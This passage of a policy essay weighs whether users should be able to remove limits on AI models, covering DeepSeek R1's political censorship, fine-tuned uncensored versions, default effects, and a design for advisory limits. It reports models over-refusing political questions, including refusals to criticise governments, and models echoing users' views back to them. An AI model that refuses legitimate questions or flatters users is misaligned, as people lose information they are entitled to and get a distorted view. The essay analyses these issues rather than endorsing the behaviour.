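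The argument for letting users remove a limit is stronger when a government sets the limit to protect itself. CEIAS cites a 2026 study in which Chinese models refused between 30 and 60 percent of 145 politically sensitive questions, while Western models refused at most 3 percent. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused to discuss subjects including protests, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship itself. Citizens who cannot discuss their government's failures with their own software have good reason to want a version without that limit.

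Limits of this kind can also reach users even when no law requires them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize governments in countries that restrict political speech, according to Fortune (2026). In the 2026 results of *Model Audit*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent, often citing a policy of non-interference. The rates are close although the companies are subject to very different governments.

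Retraining can't correct everything a government does to a model. A study in *Nature*, also reported by Fortune, found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enter AI training data and can influence models' answers about China. A model retrained to stop refusing may still repeat what it learned from those sources.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even well-meaning authorities make mistakes. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. If language models had existed in 1970, a rule that they must keep to accepted medical opinion would have seemed responsible, and every model would have told gay users that they were ill. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility. Anyone who sets a limit that nobody can remove makes the same assumption, and the limit stays in place even after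 they change their mind.

Kirk and colleagues want Tier One to stay stable over time and apply to every user and every training update, because auditors need something fixed to check while personalized models keep changing. That stability would also keep mistaken restrictions in place.

DeepSeek's political limits were easy to remove because they were mostly learned habits. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected that precise, rarely mentioned facts are the easiest to filter out of training data. The date, place and death toll of a massacre fit that description better than the ability to write a threat does. A government that wanted a durable limit could order developers to filter out an event, so the most promising method for protecting the public from weapons may also be well suited to censoring history. Users could still paste in a document about the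 event if they knew it had happened and could find one.

Few limits would be permanent in practice. A company can quickly change the rules of a hosted model, and people who have an open-weight model whose limits they can't remove can switch to another model. The risk of a lasting mistake is greatest when one authority controls all the models people can get.

### A release that nobody can reverse

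Defenders of firm limits answer that open release is also permanent. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight releases as "one-directional" because a company can't close a model once it has published the weights. A developer that keeps its model closed can still publish it later.

A simple model helps to compare the two kinds of permanence. Suppose that a government must decide whether to allow an open release, from which users could remove a certain limit, or to keep the model hosted. Let p be the probability that the limit is a mistake, and suppose that everyone will know the answer in a year. A mistaken limit costs society b for each year that it lasts. Removing a sound limit costs h for each of the T years that people keep using the model. If the government will lift the limit as soon as it proves mistaken, an open release now is better only when

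p × b > (1 − p) × h × T

If b and h are equal and people use the model for ten years, p must exceed about 91 percent. Waiting is usually wiser, because it costs one year and a bad release costs ten. But if the government will never admit a mistake, the mistaken limit also lasts for T years, and the condition becomes

p × b × T > (1 − p) × h × T

Now p only has to exceed 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real harms are hard to measure, particularly since h can range from hurt feelings to mass death. For a limit on help with weapons, h is so large that even a small chance that the limit is sound could justify keeping it. The fact that a release can't be undone is a much weaker objection to letting users remove political censorship imposed by a government that tolerates no correction.

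DeepSeek had already made the decisive choice here by publishing R1. Nobody could have recalled the model after that, whether or not Perplexity released R1 1776.

### The same freedom removes good limits

Critics of removability also point out that fine-tuning can change any behavior. People can use it to make a model speak honestly about Taiwan or to make it write threats, so anyone who publishes weights to allow the first also allows the second. Tse and colleagues add that people can remove the markers that identify text, images or video as AI-generated, which helps those who spread disinformation and makes them harder to trace.

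Someone who modifies a model carefully can still choose what to change. Microsoft trained its version of R1 on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safe behavior. Hassan and colleagues report that this version produced less than half as much harmful content as either the original or R1 1776 on 320 test requests covering misinformation, weapons, cybercrime, harassment and copyright violations. Multiverse Computing likewise says it left core safety filters intact. These are the companies' own claims, but they show that developers can lift political censorship without abandoning other limits.

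Users did not necessarily prefer the careful version. Hugging Face's pages at one point showed 57,030 monthly downloads for R1 1776 and 284 for Microsoft's model. The comparison is imperfect because the two counts may come from different months, Perplexity released its model first, and Microsoft also offered its own through Azure. Even so, a responsible modification does not drive out less responsible ones, because anyone who has the weights can still change them.

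### Users who shut themselves in

Some limits are meant to protect users' ability to change their minds. Gârbacea describes the risk of "value lock-in", where a model makes a person so comfortable with her present values that she never considers others. Gârbacea holds that autonomy requires more than getting what one wants. One must also be able to form, examine and revise those wants, and a perfectly agreeable assistant could weaken that ability while appearing to support it.

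Kirk and colleagues describe how this might happen. A model learns from the answers a user likes and gives her more of them. It gets no feedback on the answers it doesn't show her, so she gradually becomes more like her past self. They also cite evidence that models trained on human feedback repeat users' opinions to them. The woman who wants an adviser that never presents opposing views, request (b), might reject the arrangement if she could consider it from the outside, but after a few years with the adviser she may no longer be able to do so.

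One objection to upper limits is that adults may choose their own company. Monks aren't required to read atheists, and a provider that claims to know what a user would want "on reflection" can justify almost any interference. Gârbacea replies that people also have preferences about their preferences. Many users don't want to live in a filter bubble, and a model could learn that about them as readily as it learns their taste in jokes. This justifies a limit for users who want to avoid the bubble, but not for those who have thought about it and want to stay in it.

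Shared defaults have a similar effect on a larger scale. Gârbacea cites a study in which prolonged use of language models was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If a standard model makes everyone noncommittal, a user who removes its neutrality may be recovering her own voice.

The concern about lock-in supports only some upper limits. It supports requiring a model to present several viewpoints, which gives the user more to think with, but it counts against China's restrictions in R1, which kept information from the user. A person who values her future ability to change her mind could consistently want to keep the requirement and remove the restrictions.

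### What would make an upper tier legitimate?

Kirk and colleagues left open the principles for deciding what goes in each tier, but Gârbacea goes a little further. She proposes that societies settle the limits through open deliberation and processes that people can contest, as legal systems make rules for citizens who disagree about values. Her account and the cases above suggest four conditions for such limits: a public process, a narrow scope, published reasons and a working appeal.

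| | China's political restrictions in R1 | Britain's ban on threatening messages | A provider's requirement to show opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public process | The state decides, without competitive elections | An elected parliament passed it | The company decides, sometimes after public comment |
| Narrow scope | No; it covers history, protest and human rights | Yes; it covers threats of death or serious harm | Moderate; it covers contested questions |
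| Published reasons | The model often omits material without saying so | Statute, debates and court judgments | Only if the company publishes them |
| Appeal | Hard to contest an omission that one can't see | The courts | Usually within the company; users can also leave |

Narrow scope is the hardest condition to define. Gârbacea would let users personalize behavior that mainly affects themselves, such as tone, and keep behavior that affects others the same for everyone. She would allow personalization with safeguards on political and other value-laden topics, which fall in between. But she also thinks rules on factual accuracy and misinformation must be the same for everyone, and governments that censor often say they are fighting misinformation. A narrower rule would restrict only answers that help someone harm identifiable people. It would restrict threats but not arguments about history,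 including some false and hateful ones that Germany bans.

Explaining limits matters because users can't challenge a limit they don't know about. Rager and colleagues point out that most large developers, including the makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini, document little of their preference data or the resulting policies, so outsiders have to find the forbidden subjects by experiment. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model could meet some Tier Two restrictions with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support instead of a refusal. A provider could go further and have the model name the rule and who made it. A user who reads that her country's law on threats blocks her request can look up the law, which she couldn't do after a vague apology.

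The case for letting users remove a limit is weaker when the limit meets all four conditions, because it no longer reflects the taste of a few crowdworkers or a government's wish to protect itself. The limit can still be mistaken, as many laws passed by elected parliaments have been, but a working appeals process corrects mistakes sooner, and the calculation above favors caution when mistakes are short-lived. The conditions can also be less demanding where users can easily switch providers. A single provider's rule on opposing views then needs less justification, but it needs much more if the few firms that control distribution all adopt it.

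Legitimacy helps the opponents of removal less, because someone who holds the weights can remove a limit set democratically as easily as one set by a dictator. A fair procedure does give her a reason to leave the limit in place, and it gives society a stronger justification for punishing her if she removes it and then harms someone.

Laws are also legitimate only within the country that made them, but people download models from other countries. A German voter has some say in what German law forbids, but none in what Chinese law requires DeepSeek to omit or what American law lets Perplexity restore. When she downloads a model, its behavior reflects rules that other people made, and fine-tuning may be her only recourse.

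## What does a limit still do if users can remove it?

A provider can also make a limit advisory, which means publishing it and applying it by default but letting users switch it off, as OpenAI does with objectivity. An advisory limit can't stop anyone determined to remove it, but it can still affect people who never think about the setting, are unsure what they want, or would like help keeping to a rule.

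### Do people keep the default?

A default is the option people get if they make no choice. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, more than half of whom came from a single study. Each study compared people's choices when an option was the default with their choices when they had to ask for it. On average, making the option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.53 to 0.83). Where the choice was a simple yes or no, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. If 40 percent of users would ask for opposing views, an effect of that size would mean that about 67 percent would keep them if they were on by default.

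The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices, and Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold environmental preferences more strongly. Many people hold religious and political preferences even more strongly, so a balanced default might influence them less. Defaults also worked better when people took them as a recommendation, and one experiment they cite found a weaker effect when people distrusted whoever had set the default. A user who thinks AI companies are politically biased may change a default because the company chose it.

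Researchers disagree about how much to trust this kind of evidence. Defaults are one type of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect size of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone, it was 0.62. But the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests publication bias, meaning that successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones.

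Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that combines several corrections for this bias. The average effect fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they estimated 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and called the evidence undecided. That group also includes other techniques, such as changing the range of options, so 0.12 is not an estimate for defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own set of studies for publication bias. They found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

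Even critics of nudging tend to make an exception for defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) do so explicitly in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but they cite the 2019 analysis as evidence, so they don't add independent support. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), the behavioral scientists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn argue that the overall averages are meaningless, with or without corrections, because they combine interventions as different as serving cafeteria customers bigger portions of pasta and texting teenagers reminders to go to bed. But they think some defaults, such as automatic registration as an organ donor, do have large effects.

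Later work hasn't settled the matter. An analysis abstracted in New Economics Papers (2025) pooled earlier meta-analyses of behavior change and found an average effect of 0.063 after correcting for publication bias. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reviews another such synthesis, in which the average effect fell from 0.27 to practically zero after one correction. The group of interventions that includes defaults had the largest average, 0.40, although the difference between groups could be due to chance.

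The review also reports that nudges are no less effective when people know about them, so a provider can announce its default without weakening it. But nudges work mainly on people who already wanted the option. A balanced default would therefore help a user who likes the idea of hearing the other side but would never get around to asking for it, and would do little for a user who dislikes the idea.

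The evidence suggests that a default would keep many people under a limit, but it isn't enough to predict a 27-percentage-point effect for any particular chatbot. None of these syntheses covers the values of an AI adviser.

### How many people change a chatbot's settings?

No AI company appears to have published the share of its users who write custom instructions or choose a personality. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains how to pick a base style and tone from a menu but doesn't include the number of people who do.

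There is some indirect evidence that few users change a default. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users mostly had to select a slower "reasoning" model themselves. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began deciding when a question needed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Choosing a model is different from choosing its values, and some of the rise may have come from curiosity about a new product, but very few free users had been making the choice themselves.

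In an older example, usability researcher Jared Spool collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5 percent had changed anything. Chatbots may be different because a user can type "stop giving me the other side" in the middle of a conversation instead of finding a menu. Even if companies published figures on the use of their settings pages, those figures would miss everyone who changes a model's behavior this way.

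### How much effort should switching it off take?

An advisory limit can also add friction, meaning extra effort. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) define "sludge" as something that inhibits an action by increasing friction. A notice that users must read and confirm before changing a setting is a small amount of sludge.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found no significant link between a default's strength and how easy it was to switch away. They caution that the effort required hardly varied across the experiments, while in real policies it sometimes varies a great deal. In Chile, for example, people could at first opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarized statement. If a provider required comparable effort to remove a limit, many users would give up on a change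 they were entitled to make, so the limit would no longer be advisory. Kirk and colleagues ask only that the friction be proportionate.

Friction can also weaken a default by making people think. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. A notice that makes a user pause may therefore help her follow her own preference rather than the default. That suits an advisory limit, which is meant to be removed only deliberately. The pause may stop someone annoyed by a single answer, but a person who decided a week ago that she wants a one-sided adviser will click through it.

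### A standard that other people can use

In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that laws make statements about acceptable conduct as well as punishing people. These statements can change social norms, which other people then do much of the work of enforcing. Police rarely catch people littering or smoking where it is forbidden, but a stranger may complain. Sunstein added that a law defended on these grounds should improve the norm, not just please supporters who wanted to make the statement. The same condition applies to AI companies.

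H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) gives a second reason to value a rule that nobody enforces. Hart was answering the nineteenth-century theory that laws are orders backed by threats. He pointed out that a gunman also backs his orders with a threat, and his victim may feel obliged to hand over her money but has no obligation to do so. People who accept a rule treat it as a reason for their own behavior and as a basis for criticizing others. Hart asked why legal theory should concentrate on the "bad man", who cares only about penalties, when there is also the "puzzled man", who would do what is required if told what it was.

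An advisory limit mainly helps users who haven't decided how their AI should behave. Someone who sets up a religious or financial adviser may never have wondered whether it should mention objections. A published rule raises the question and suggests an answer. It also gives other people a standard to check the adviser against. If a user mentions that her adviser tells her divorce is always wrong, a friend can ask whether it follows the standard on opposing views. A school could accept only advisers that follow it. Anyone with access to an adviser could test it by asking 100 contested questions and counting the answers that include a second view.

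OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its Model Spec. It writes in *The power of personalized AI* that people can use the Spec to see whether a response they dislike is a bug or a conscious choice and, if it is a choice, to read the rationale. A user who modifies an AI adviser makes her own choice, and the published standard lets others see where she departed from it.

The comparison with law is imperfect. A company's rule lacks a statute's authority, and users may see it as just the company's preference unless it meets something like the conditions for a legitimate upper tier. Hart also thought that a legal system needs sanctions, because without them people who obey voluntarily would be at the mercy of those who don't. A neighbor who receives threats is in that position, because a rule that only considerate people follow doesn't protect him.

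### Users who want to be held to a rule

Some people want a limit when they are calm but expect to want it removed later. Mertens and colleagues describe a program called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay raises into retirement savings. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent. They could drop out at any time, but most stayed for years. These employees had chosen to join, so some might have saved more anyway, but the program shows that people will keep a commitment they are free to abandon.

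A user of a companion app could make a similar commitment. She might ask it to stop chatting at midnight and to encourage her to see her friends, and have the provider wait two days before acting on any request to change these rules. The limit is her own Tier Three choice, which the provider enforces against her later impulses. This avoids much of the paternalism in other upper limits, since nobody has to guess what she would want on reflection. She should still be able to delete the companion immediately, in case the arrangement turns out badly for her.

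British gamblers can go further and bar themselves from all licensed online gambling sites for at least six months, through a scheme called GAMSTOP. It works because operators have to check whether a customer has signed up. The scheme doesn't cover unlicensed sites, just as a provider's two-day wait doesn't cover a model on the user's own laptop.

### A design for the second request

Kirk and colleagues would keep outright refusals mostly for Tier One. They proposed warnings at Tier Two with restrictions in mind, but a provider could treat a requirement in much the same way. For the user's request (b), an adviser that never presents opposing views, this could work as follows:

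1. By default, the adviser answers a contested question bluntly and from within her religion, then adds a sentence or two on what people who disagree believe. It doesn't do this when she asks for a recipe.
2. When she asks it to stop, the app displays a short notice that names the rule and the company that made it, and gives the reason: after months of hearing one side, she may find it hard to judge how good the other side's case is. The notice offers narrower choices, such as dropping opposing views on religion only or for a month. If she confirms, the app complies and doesn't nag her again.
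3. The altered adviser carries a visible mark, such as "Opposing views off", at the top of each conversation. The mark stays on any copy of the adviser that she shares and on any conversation she exports. It does not mention her religion, and the provider doesn't report the change to anyone.
4. She can restore the default with one click. If she wishes, she can also set a waiting period for switching it off again.

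The choice of scope in step 2 matters because settings can apply more widely than users expect. According to OpenAI, a new ChatGPT personality applies to all chats, including existing ones, and saved memories can override parts of it. A saved remark such as "she hates hearing the other side" could likewise turn off balance without notice. The app should therefore base the mark on periodic tests of the adviser's behavior rather than just the position of a switch.

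This design changes what Tier Two requires. In the strict framework, T₂ contains no one-sided answers to contested questions. Here it includes those that follow a notice and carry a mark. The user can remove the balance requirement, but the notice and the mark remain binding as long as somebody else runs the model.

| Part of the design | On a host | On the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing views by default | Apply until she switches them off | Apply if the developer trained the habit in and she leaves it alone |
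| Notice with a reason | The app can always show it | Depends on the software she uses, which she can replace |
| Mark on the altered adviser | The provider controls it | She can delete it |
| Waiting period | The provider can enforce it | She can bypass it |
| Checks against the standard | Outsiders can test the service if the provider lets them | Anyone can test the published original, but only she can test her copy |

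When users run models locally, it makes more sense to mark the original files. A developer can attach a digital signature to the files it publishes, which lets anyone confirm that they are unchanged. A user who alters the model can delete a warning label, but she can't produce the developer's signature for her version. However, the signature covers only the files, so it would still be valid if she left them untouched and wrote "never mention other views" in her standing instructions.

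### Removing one limit instead of all of them

An advisory limit is useful even if many users switch it off, because it gives them less reason to leave the provider than a limit they can't remove. A user who leaves for a model she runs at home is no longer covered by the provider's monitoring or its filters against threats.

Suppose a service shows opposing views to its 10,000 users. If users can't switch these views off, 200 leave to run their own models. If they can, 1,000 switch them off and another 20 leave for other reasons.

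| | Compulsory | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Still receive opposing views | 9,800 | 8,980 |
| Still under the provider's other limits | 9,800 | 9,980 |

In this invented example, the provider gives up balance for 820 users by making the rule advisory, but keeps another 180 behind its other safeguards. It gains little if those 180 only want to discuss theology, but the change may be worthwhile if some of them would otherwise have acquired a model that writes threats. The argument fails for the limit on threats itself, because a provider that let users switch that limit off would be supplying the model it hopes they won't find elsewhere.

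### Will the people who need it most switch it off?

Users who switch off a limit, like those who leave a provider, may be the ones who most need it. Switching it off is much easier than moving to another model, so an advisory limit may protect fewer vulnerable users than a compulsory one would.

One objection is that the users most at risk will be the ones who remove the limit. The best reply is that they stay with the provider, which can still offer support, keep other limits in place and make it easy to return to the default. Some will also have set a waiting period before they needed it. This reply is reasonable for political advice, where each person who keeps the default reduces the total harm. The objection still holds for dependency, because a limit that protects only people who were never at risk has failed, however many of them there are.

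### Could visible exceptions weaken the norm?

If people keep seeing advisers marked "Opposing views off", they may conclude that nobody follows the rule. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2006) tested a similar effect in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal pieces of fossil wood. When the researchers used a sign to complain that many past visitors had taken wood, about 8 percent of the pieces they had marked disappeared. When they used a sign to ask people not to take any, under 2 percent disappeared.

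A provider should make the mark visible only to people who use the altered adviser or read what it wrote. The notice should give the reason for the rule without mentioning how many users have switched it off. The provider could share those numbers with researchers and auditors, so that it doesn't hide a failing rule from everybody.

That deals with most of the objection, but some users may display the mark with pride. People who alter models already advertise them as "uncensored", and a political group might do the same with "Opposing views off". Neutral wording would help a little, but it wouldn't preserve the rule as a norm in a group where most members had switched it off.

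### Will providers stop enforcing limits they could enforce?

Flattery keeps some users coming back, and checking requests costs money. A company might therefore argue that a limit is only advisory because users can get around it, even on servers where the company could enforce it.

A company shouldn't write threats for its customers just because somebody can download a model that will, since most of those customers will never download one. A sound policy would make a limit advisory only if removing it mainly affects the user, or if the harm to others stays small unless very many people remove it. That decision wouldn't depend on whether people running models at home can escape the limit. The company would publish each change from compulsory to advisory with its reasons, and outsiders would test whether the remaining compulsory limits still worked.

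But a company has to be willing to adopt that policy, and the companies that would gain from looser limits also write most of the rules. An advisory tier makes it easier for a provider acting in bad faith to loosen limits. This objection holds wherever no regulator or independent auditor can overrule the provider's classification of limits as advisory.

### For which harms is an advisory limit enough?

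A limit that users can remove is not enough to guard against mass-casualty weapons. A single person who switches it off could kill many people, and that person is the least likely to be swayed by a default or a notice.

A notice is also inadequate for threats and abuse. It might make an impulsive user reconsider, so it is worth having on a home computer, where nothing stronger is available. On a hosted service, the provider should refuse request (c), because the neighbor hasn't consented and has no control over the setting.

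The case for a removable limit is strongest for political polarization. Most of the benefit of a requirement to show opposing views comes from the large majority of users who leave it on. Turning it off is lawful, and making it compulsory would drive some of the users who object to abandon every other safeguard too. An advisory limit is adequate here as long as most users keep it and those who don't aren't concentrated in one town or movement. If a provider found that 60 percent of its users had turned the rule off, it would need to improve the rule or explain it better.

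A limit that users can remove is adequate protection against flattery and emotional dependency for adults who drift into bad habits or want help keeping to a rule of their own, but not for children or people who are already dependent. Companies that host models should keep some protections that these users can't switch off when they are distressed, such as an offer of human help when a user talks about suicide. On a home computer, users can remove even those protections, whatever the developer intended, and a friend who notices a change in the user may be the only safeguard left.
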